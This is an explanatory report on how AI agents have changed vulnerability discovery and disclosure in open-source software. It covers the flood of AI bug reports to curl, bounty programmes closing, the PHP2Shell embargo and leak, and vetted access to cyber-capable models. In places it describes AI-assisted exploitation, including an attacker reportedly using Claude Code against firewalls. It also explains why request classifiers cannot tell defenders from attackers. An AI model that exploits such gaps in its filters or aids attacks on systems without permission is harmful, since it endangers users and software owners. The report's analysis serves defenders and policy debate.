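Someone who can't read code can't check whether a flaw flagged by an agent is real before reporting it. They must either drop it or pass it on, and passing it on takes almost no effort. This is how a $20 agent run left a maintainer with 20 hours of work in the earlier cost example. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, warns that a single low-quality report may take hours or days to evaluate, even if it describes something the software is supposed to allow.

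Cash rewards, known as bug bounties, give people another reason to send reports they can't check. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real flaw, and one in 50 of a person's reports is right. An agent can write 50 reports in an evening, and the sender earns $500. If each report takes two hours to check, checking all 50 takes the project 100 hours.

Many of these senders are sincere. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other products. He wrote in slides for a talk that many reporters believe they have found something because they cannot tell an AI's false statements from its true ones. He put the share of such submissions at 30% to 70%, though he found the exact rate hard to assess.

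Stenberg tried several ways to discourage them, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He added a question about AI use to the submission form. Three or four people admitted using it, and after that nobody did. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

### Projects that stopped paying

curl had paid for flaws since 2019. It stopped on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg described on his blog, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software, later paused new submissions because of the influx of AI-assisted research, SecurityWeek reported. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, had relied on that money. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

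In March 2026 Google began asking for stronger proof in reports to its reward programme for open-source software, such as a reproduction of the problem or a patch that the project had already accepted. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) called this a ban on AI-generated reports, but the Google statement it quoted asked only for better evidence. The stricter rules were not enough, and from 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of flaws in Google's open-source products. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google has promised an update in early 2027.

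By the time Google gave up, curl's reports had been mostly good for about half a year. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which would explain the difference if money attracts careless reports. The evidence is weak, though, because AI models were improving over the same months and the two programmes cover very different software.

### When the reports became correct

Stenberg dates the change at curl to about March 2026. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, he said that reports were better than ever, but that curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one public holiday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours. He noted in his weekly email of 18 May that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier.

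For each real flaw, the curl team has to confirm the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, identify the affected versions, write a public explanation and correspond with the finder. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he worried about his teammates.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June that curl had 18 confirmed flaws waiting for its next release and expected to publish more than 70 CVEs in 2026. This didn't necessarily mean that curl had been dangerous, since every flaw found in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity, and the last serious one dated from October 2023.

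An accurate report may still describe an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. When the AI scan OSS-Scanner produced 45 findings about curl, the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

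The shortage of people to check findings extends well beyond curl. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results as of 22 May 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 |
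| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixes made | 97 |

If the unreviewed findings were as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 19,000 of them were real flaws. The true number may be lower, because reviewers often start with the most promising cases. Results also vary between organizations. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, found that about 30% of the flaws that leading models reported in its own products were false, although the rate fell once the models had more information about those products.

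The public catalogue has grown too. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, and another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing. The timing fits his explanation, since Google's analysts counted 5,045 new disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, for The Record). *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

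These totals leave out the work of checking reports that turn out to be false, because those never get a CVE number. They also overstate the danger, since attackers use only about 1.4% of catalogued flaws by VulnCheck's estimate, and that share has stayed stable as the total has grown.

### Do different models find the same flaws?

Maintainers who run an AI model on their own code may still need to read reports from strangers, because different models can find different flaws. In November 2026, Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, published a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 examined the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same search method and checks. The models raised 446 possible flaws. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, which left 121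 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each raised by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), a copy of Echo's press release.

Most of the 121 reported flaws remain unproven. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo used automated testing on the 55 that the models had rated high or critical, and confirmed 31 as high-severity. The searches cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. In total, that is about $11 for each confirmed high-severity flaw, not counting the cost of checks.

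The models also gave flaws different severity ratings. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classed it as documented behaviour, not a flaw. Testing showed that its severity was low. A maintainer's first impression of the issue would have depended on which model the reporter used.

Echo has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a service that runs several models. Outsiders cannot repeat its test, because Echo has not named the three projects while their maintainers are still dealing with the flaws. Some of the disagreement between models may also be chance. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, a guide to a free scanning tool, warns that a second run on the same code can give entirely different results. Measuring the role of chance would require comparing how much the models disagree with how much repeated runs of one model disagree.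 However, the security firm SRLabs reached a similar conclusion with four other models and two programs, reporting in *Beyond Fable* that each model found different kinds of flaw.

Maintainers can get many duplicate reports even when any two searchers rarely find the same flaw. Suppose each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. Two people would both find it only once in 400 tries, but if 200 people search, the maintainer can expect ten reports of it.

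Defenders can't count on finding every flaw first. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, a maintainer who searches once has a 95% chance of missing it, and one who searches 20 times still has a 36% chance. Real searches are not independent, as this calculation assumes, and some flaws are much easier to find than others. Even so, a defender who relies on a single run of a single model will probably miss flaws that an attacker could find.

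### Do reports still deserve special treatment?

When Filippo Valsorda led the security team for the programming language Go, he told new members that they could ignore any feedback except vulnerability reports. Finders gave maintainers scarce knowledge and kept it secret until there was a fix, so maintainers owed them a prompt reply and public credit. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that this reasoning no longer holds, because maintainers can now get the same knowledge by running a model. Attackers can too, which makes the finder's secrecy less valuable. Maintainers are now short of time to work out which flaws are real, and a finder can help with that only if the maintainers already trust them.

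Valsorda assumed that models find roughly the same bugs for everyone, but Echo's test is evidence against that. A stranger who used a different model may well have found something new. Valsorda conceded that not everyone could run the best models yet, but expected open-weight models to catch up within one to three months. A month later, AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind.

These objections do not refute the point about checking time. If a maintainer has ten hours a week for security, what matters is whether strangers' reports or the maintainer's own scans turn up more real flaws in that time. If most of the reports are false, checking them could be the worse use of those hours even if strangers find flaws that the scans miss.

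People had already been arguing about this on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. In May, a month before Valsorda's essay, a participant writing as ROI AI objected to a maintainer's doubts about flaws found with AI. ROI AI had used AI to report a dozen issues to OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, and said that nobody there had called any of them invalid or duplicate. ROI AI argued that even duplicates are useful because they help a team decide what to fix first. The participant was also angry that OpenStack had discussed a serious flaw in public, and would not have reported it had they known this would happen. They argued that public discussion makes it easier to use AI to collect sensitive details that engineers accidentally reveal.

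That last objection is the strongest. Even if an attacker could find the same flaw with a model, a public discussion saves them the search and most of the checking. The argument about duplicates is reasonable if several people have confirmed the same flaw, but agreement between models is weak evidence that a flaw is real. In Echo's test, all three models reported eight suspected flaws in common, and only one of the eight survived the filtering.

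Another exchange on the list supports Valsorda's view that judging flaws is now the harder part. In February, Joe Malcolm looked at three flaws that Anthropic had used as examples of its models' discoveries. None seemed to have a CVE number, and two did not seem to have been included in a release. SRLabs' *AI verification bottleneck* reports that he asked whether the maintainers agreed that the flaws mattered.

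curl went further than Valsorda initially thought wise. It refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Valsorda had called this excessive, but a few days later could think of no argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users. Stenberg's account of the month, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), describes immediate relief among the maintainers and time to work on neglected code. No emergency occurred. He acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited, and that a wave of duplicates might be waiting. curl is also unusually well tested, so a project with serious undiscovered flaws would take a bigger risk by doing the same.

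### Who could do the checking instead?

The most thorough remedy is for experts to check findings before maintainers see them. In Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. They then investigate, discard false findings and write patches, which the maintainers can accept or refuse. OpenAI supplies the models and gives the projects subscriptions and usage credits. By late June the engineers had worked on 19 projects and found hundreds of security issues.

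Expert time is the main requirement, and maintainers still have to do their share of the work. In early June, a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and sent the maintainers 22 issues. They treated one as a vulnerability. The rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. The list was manageable and much of it was useful, but a project outside the programme has to find its own experts.

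The PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, offers a shared team instead. In its guide for maintainers, it gives almost the opposite advice to Valsorda's. It tells them to acknowledge every report within a few days, because people who hear nothing may eventually publish the flaw on their own. It also reminds them that a report is only a claim, so they should ask who could trigger the problem, what an attacker would gain and which versions are affected, and they may answer that the software works as designed. The foundation warns them never to run a stranger's proof of concept on their own computer, since it could steal the passwords they use to publish software.

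Following the guide takes a volunteer several sittings per report. The foundation asks maintainers who receive large numbers of low-effort AI reports to forward them to its security team, which will reproduce the findings and remove duplicates. This shifts the work to the foundation, where one specialist team can serve many small projects that could never each employ a specialist. If the number of reports keeps growing, however, that team will face the same backlog.

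Asking for a patch with each report moves some of the work back to the finder. Google now directs researchers to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Finders who have to produce a working patch have more reason to drop a weak suspicion. Agents are good at writing patches, so a beginner could often supply one. But a beginner who can't judge the finding can't judge the patch either. The backwards finding from OSS-Scanner came with a suggested patch that would have done harm, and the maintainers had to know curl well to see that.

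Maintainers can also run the tools themselves. curl uses several AI scanners, including OpenAI's Codex Security. GitHub's free tool takes an hour or two on a medium-sized project, but it can use up a large share of a user's AI quota, and GitHub recommends several runs. At the prices in Echo's test, ten runs would cost between $220 and $3,030, depending on the model. Maintainers still have to check all the results, but they can run the scans when they have time to deal with them, whereas strangers' reports can arrive at any time.

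Money for that time is scarce. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from authors at the computing society ACM that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep. Two of curl's larger sponsors each give $1,000 a month, enough for 20 hours of checking at $50 an hour. Stenberg wants the companies that build curl into their products to pay for more developers through support contracts. During the July pause, only paying customers could still get security help, which gave these companies a reason to sign up. No new customers did, and Stenberg concluded that the companies were not worried.

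## How long can a flaw be kept secret before it is fixed?

People who find a flaw commonly give the software maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish it. Coding agents make waiting that long riskier, because other people are more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime or work it out from a hint. The biggest test so far came in October 2026, with two flaws in the programming language PHP. The people preparing the patch kept the flaws secret for ten weeks, but word leaked just before they were ready. Attackers then took longer to succeed than officials had expected.

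### What a 90-day embargo assumes

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw and the software's maker agree when to publish it. Until then, everyone who knows about it keeps it secret, which is called an embargo. Only the finder and the company need to know about a flaw in one company's phone app, but dozens of organisations may learn early about a flaw in shared software like PHP, because the companies that distribute the software or host websites also need time to prepare.

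Deadlines exist partly because makers did not always take reports seriously. Valsorda recalls a time when well-meaning researchers often received legal threats, and says that those who published everything without waiting forced the industry to change. A deadline preserves some of that pressure. The best-known deadline is set by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Its rules, adopted in 2021, give a maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker meets the deadline, Google publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days to release a patch.

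A long embargo protects users only if others are unlikely to find the flaw before the patch comes out. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that an attacker finds it. Over a 13-week embargo, the total chance is about 12%. If cheap agents attract more searchers and the weekly chance rises to 5%, the total is about 49%. The maker would then have to fix the flaw in about two and a half weeks to bring the total chance back down to 12%.

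These numbers are invented, and the true chance varies greatly between flaws. In Echo's test of three models, most suspected flaws turned up in only one model's results, so one extra searcher may add little risk. But a program as widely used as PHP attracts many searchers.

The customary timetable also depends on attackers needing time to turn a hint or a patch into a working attack. Attackers can study a patch to see what its maker changed, so users need to install it before an attack is ready. If agents cut the attackers' work from weeks to hours, someone who updates once a month will usually be too late. The 30 days that Google allows for installing a patch before it publishes the flaw's details would then protect fewer people.

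### Is a rumour enough?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, argued in August 2026 that attackers may need much less than a patch. Willison (2026) summarised the account on his blog. Developers had shared a fix publicly so that others could discuss it. Such discussion normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes, his website began receiving probes that seemed to be looking for the flaw. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code.

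Madhavapeddy then had his own agents look for the flaw, with only a rough idea of what it involved. They found it, and he wrote that he could have exploited it well before the patch was public. He used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that attackers could run too.

Someone who hears a rumour of a flaw learns that there is something to find and roughly where it is. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and an agent can examine each one for $2. Searching them all costs $2,000, and if the agent finds nothing, the searcher can't tell whether to try again. If a rumour narrows the search to ten files, the search costs $20, and if it fails, the searcher knows that another attempt is worthwhile. An agent following a rumour therefore works under much the same conditions as in a benchmark.

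Willison thought discovery at this speed looked incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes, and that they would need new procedures. He also quoted Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. Craig-Wood's wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so he was releasing fixes before the flaws had one. Schneier also wrote in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) that a mere rumour is enough for an agent, but he added no new evidence.

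The ten-minute probes are weak evidence of what attackers can do with a rumour. They followed a public fix, which reveals far more than a rumour, and none of them is known to have worked. Websites also receive automated probes all the time, so some may have arrived by coincidence. Madhavapeddy's search is better evidence about rumours, but it involved only one flaw, and he knew OCaml well and knew that the flaw was real. An outsider would also waste money on false rumours.

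According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's main proposals are that projects develop fixes in private and release new versions continuously, and that companies that carry web traffic block known attacks before they reach sites that have not updated. This blocking is known in the industry as virtual patching.

### Two flaws in PHP

In 2024, two years before the public heard about the PHP flaws, a developer fixing a problem found in an outside security audit noticed signs of another. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, and every fix the security team considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this delay a structural failure.

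On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began another audit of PHP, which OpenAI paid for through Patch the Planet. On 11 August, Calif reported that the problem from 2024 could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported it on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz used the same model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

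Three teams reported the same mistake within 13 days, which is good evidence that someone who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only one who has. The searches were not entirely independent, since Calif and Wiz both used an OpenAI model and OpenAI had funded Calif's audit. But Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, so attackers could have tried the same search. They might still have lacked the expertise, because Calif also said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

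Accounts of the flaws' age differ, mostly because they count from different events. *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's own account (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), uses both "more than a decade" and "decades". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a two-year-old bug. The oldest affected version that Wiz names is PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so the problem is at least 14 years old. PHP's developers have known about part of it for two years. "Decades" may refer to the early design choices behind the flaws, but Wiz gives no evidence that anyone could have exploited them that long ago.

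### Ten weeks of secrecy and a leak

After Calif's report, everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation made the repair their top priority, eventually working around the clock and on weekends. Meanwhile, Cloudflare, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies prepared ways to protect customers who couldn't update immediately. The group planned to publish on 22 October.

The earliest exploitation attempts described in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) took place on 17 October. Either someone had leaked the secret or another searcher had found the flaws, but the published accounts do not show which. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online.

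PHP then told its users to expect a release the next day. According to Redmond (2026), *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, the notice said that there were two critical flaws but not what they were or which versions had them. That was slightly more than the PHP Foundation had advised other projects to reveal. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026), published in August, warned that vague teasers invite people to look for the flaws, and recommended announcing only the date and that a security release was coming. But someone running a bank's website needs to know how serious a problem is before keeping staff up all night, so useful warnings tend to inform attackers too.

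Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped others develop attack code. Then, early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard published versions of its products that contained the fix, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. The Foundation accused Chainguard of letting attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

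PHP released the patches later that day. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), developer Daniel Scherzer had sent in the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep.

By then the British and EU cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline. Greig reported that hundreds of sites went offline, while Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, wrote of dozens. Banks and airlines in Japan also shut down services. The leak did harm by causing these interruptions, whether or not an attacker would have reached any of the sites.

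Publication led to a sharp rise in attempted attacks. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. If those totals were roughly 5,000 and 50,000, the hourly rate rose more than a hundredfold. By the next day the total was in the millions. Some of this traffic may have come from researchers and curious bystanders, and few of the attempts seem to have worked.

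### The harm known so far

As of 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". But researchers at the security startup Tolmo built a working exploit in less than a day.

The first well-documented successful attacks came on 24 October, against decoy servers set up by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi warned that his setup made the attack easier, so his results don't show how often it would work elsewhere. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 26 October the US cyber agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

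The Israeli security company Dream says a Chinese attacker broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. It says the attacker adapted the exploit to one maker's firewalls and combined it with another flaw. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government, and there the attacker obtained passwords and a map of the network. Dream also found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code and Chinese AI models. CISA declined to comment on Dream's findings (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

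If Dream is right, most of these break-ins happened two or three days after the patch came out. Firewall owners usually can't install a PHP patch themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer to issue an update. The embargo may therefore have been too short for some products that contain PHP, although it was long enough for other people to find the flaws.

Ordinary websites seem to have done better. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no WordPress site was known to have been compromised by 30 October, although more than 22 million systems were potentially exposed. PHP no longer updates versions older than 8.2, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

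The patch was also incomplete, despite ten weeks of secret work by some of the best-equipped teams in the industry. Wiz had written that the patch removed every variant of the problem, but *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP repaired seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by the earlier fix.

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates support this, because the first known attempts to exploit them came more than two months after Calif's report. An attacker could still have found the flaws earlier and used them without being detected.

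### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI drew on the PHP response to propose a procedure for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also have AI models look for related flaws and ways around the fix.
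2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, while a hosting company prepares a temporary protection.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included CISA and the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
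5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

OpenAI proposes three tests for deciding who learns of a flaw early: whether an organisation can protect others, needs time to prepare, and can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant should receive only the information it needs for its role, which might be signs of an attack or, in some cases, a working exploit. The group would reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it, or repair delays increased the danger to users.

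The hardest test to apply is whether an organisation can keep the secret. Chainguard would have passed the other two tests, because it distributes software to many customers and needed time to prepare. Calif had found one of the flaws itself, so telling fewer distributors would not have prevented its mistake with the video. An embargo could require participants to publish nothing about the flaw, including demonstrations and software containing the fix, until the maintainers give a signal. That rule would address both failures, but only if participants followed it.

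OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long embargoes should last, how to weigh early warnings against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. Its most contentious question is whether governments or operators should use a flaw to get into and patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log into. In the longer term, OpenAI imagines continuous scanning of the whole internet that either alerts site owners or repairs their systems automatically. Automatic repair could help a small charity that never installs updates, but it could also break the charity's website without anyone noticing.

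The plan has a further weakness if rumours are as useful as Madhavapeddy thinks. Alongside the plan, OpenAI announced that the PHP flaws were "among several significant vulnerabilities" it had already found and was working to fix. It did not name the products, so this probably helps attackers very little, but naming even one might have been enough to start a search.

### Fixed deadlines or open-ended ones

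Neither OpenAI's 2026 plan nor its earlier policy sets a fixed deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced OpenAI's rules for reporting flaws that the company finds in other people's software, with timelines open-ended by default. The rules, set out in *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), cover both commercial and open-source software. The 2026 plan is stricter in one respect, because it names events that should make the group reconsider the date.

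Google and Anthropic use fixed time limits. Google's Project Zero has a 90-day deadline. In July 2025 it also began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls, to alert companies that build on the product. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it promised to publish details of the flaws it had found within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting them.

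A 90-day deadline would have fallen on 9 November, so PHP's October release would have met it. A deadline might have made more difference in 2024, when the security team couldn't choose between imperfect repairs. No outside finder was waiting to publish, so the team could put off the decision. Without a deadline, any maintainer who is busy or undecided might delay a repair in the same way.

The argument for flexible deadlines is that some flaws are difficult to fix, and that agents now send maintainers many real flaws at once. A maintainer who receives 50 in a month can't give each one the attention it needs within 90 days. Fixed deadlines could then lead to rushed patches, or to flaws being published before anyone has had time to fix them.

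### Shorter, longer or none at all

Supporters of shorter embargoes argue that secrecy becomes less useful each week. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) lists Madhavapeddy among those calling for faster releases. The three reports about PHP within two weeks strongly support this argument. A shorter embargo works best when the fix is simple and the maker can install it for everyone, as DJI could on its own servers. For PHP, a two-week deadline would probably have produced a worse patch, and distributors would have had almost no time to prepare.

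Others would accept a longer embargo if more defenders could use the time. The best reason is that a few companies can protect millions of sites, including many that will never install the patch. But every extra participant might leak the secret. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten participants and 40% with 50. So it would make sense to tell a few large hosting and traffic companies early, and most other organisations only shortly before release. Small hosting companies would get less time to prepare, which is unfair to their customers, but a leak would hurt those customers too.

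Fixing flaws in public from the start would save maintainers the work of keeping them secret, and everyone would learn about them at the same time. PHP's developers did roughly this with a related flaw that became public two days after the October patches. They judged that it affected only sites with an unusual combination of settings and code. They recommended a temporary protection and released the fix about four weeks later, in the regular update, according to Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). This seems reasonable when few people are at risk and they can protect themselves until the fix arrives. It would have been reckless for the original flaws, because most websites run on PHP and attackers could have started working on attacks before a patch existed.

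Valsorda goes further and thinks embargoes matter much less now that attackers can run the same searches as everyone else. He also thinks attackers probably face the same checking bottleneck as defenders. The PHP case supports him on the bottleneck, since the attack code the Foundation examined on the night of the leak did not work. But attack attempts surged after the announcement, which is strong evidence against his view of embargoes. Publication would have made little difference if most attackers had already known about the flaws.

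His argument may hold better for minor flaws in small programs, because a maintainer who could fix one today gains little by organising an embargo.

### What would settle the disagreement

According to an M-Trends report cited in the same comment under Schneier's post, attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch. This often-cited average doesn't show whether patches usually come too late. If attackers started using nine flaws ten days after their patches and one flaw 160 days before its patch, the average would be the same, although users had time to install nine of the ten patches. The full range of delays would show how often patches come in time.

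Projects could also record how often somebody else reports the same flaw during an embargo, and how soon. PHP received a second report on the same day as the first and a third within two weeks. If that is typical of serious flaws, 90 days is too long for most of them. But PHP may have been exceptional because so many people were searching it for flaws, in which case 90 days may still suit less popular software. These records would omit flaws found by attackers, who don't report them, but would still give a rough idea of how often flaws are rediscovered.

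An experiment could test the rumour argument. Researchers would take flaws that makers had already fixed, but too recently for the models to have learned about them in training. For each flaw, one agent in a closed environment would get only the program, another a vague rumour, and a third the patch. The researchers would then compare how long each agent took to produce a working exploit and how much it cost.

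If agents with a rumour were almost as fast as those with the patch, Madhavapeddy would be right, and even naming the product in a notice could be dangerous. If agents with no information were almost as fast, Valsorda would be right, and secrecy would help defenders very little. If only the agents with the patch succeeded quickly, embargoes would still be worth keeping, and makers should concentrate on getting patches installed within hours of release.

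## Who should be allowed to use the most capable tools?

Anyone can use the public versions of the strongest models to check their own code. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began restricting the riskier security abilities to vetted users, partly to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. This head start is most useful to large companies that can fix and update their own products, and does little for people who depend on software that nobody repairs.

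### How access works now

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a trial of trusted access, the industry's term for giving a model's stronger security abilities only to users whose identity or purpose the company has checked. Two months later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* went further and said the company did not plan to make a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In early June it added about 150 more in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported.

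OpenAI chose a wider group of users than Glasswing's. A week after Glasswing began, the company said it would give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Both companies have since moved to tiered access. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving the Glasswing members into the highest one. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

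| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary account | No application needed | Reviewing code, repairing known flaws, sorting security alerts |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised mock attacks, developing exploits |
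| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, standard | No application needed | Reviewing and repairing code, planning for threats |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Triage, analysing malicious software, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research |
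| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval | Finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes |

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a passport or similar document and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It names independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters as suitable applicants, and lists no required qualifications. A serious amateur could therefore plausibly get in, though someone who is only curious about a gadget might struggle to describe any security work.

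The next tier is much harder to enter. An established testing firm needs outside proof of its work, such as a recent credit for finding a CVE. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier together with the US government.

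Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, among other things, in all three tiers, and it normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also said it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where a government could force an organisation to hand over its access.

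At OpenAI, the benefits also depend on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but individuals with Blue still get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which did so well in the reverse-engineering tests, and on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Although OpenAI argued for wide access, it keeps its top security models for organisations. Anthropic began with about 50 partners but now offers individuals its top security models, the current Mythos models, through Defense Access.

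OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI at first opened the model to only a small number of approved customers, out of concern that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen their attacks.

OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. For the owner of a robot vacuum, that covers the vacuum but not the maker's servers. An approved owner who asked an agent to examine both would break the rules, perhaps without realising which software runs on the vacuum and which on the servers.

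### Why a filter confuses defenders with attackers

For users without special approval, the companies rely partly on training the model to refuse dangerous requests and partly on classifiers, automatic filters that scan requests for signs of misuse. A filter works mainly from the conversation. If someone asks an AI to demonstrate that a gym locker opens to a leftover factory code, the request could come from the manufacturer, the gym's manager or a thief, and all three might word it identically. The filter has no way to confirm which of them has permission.

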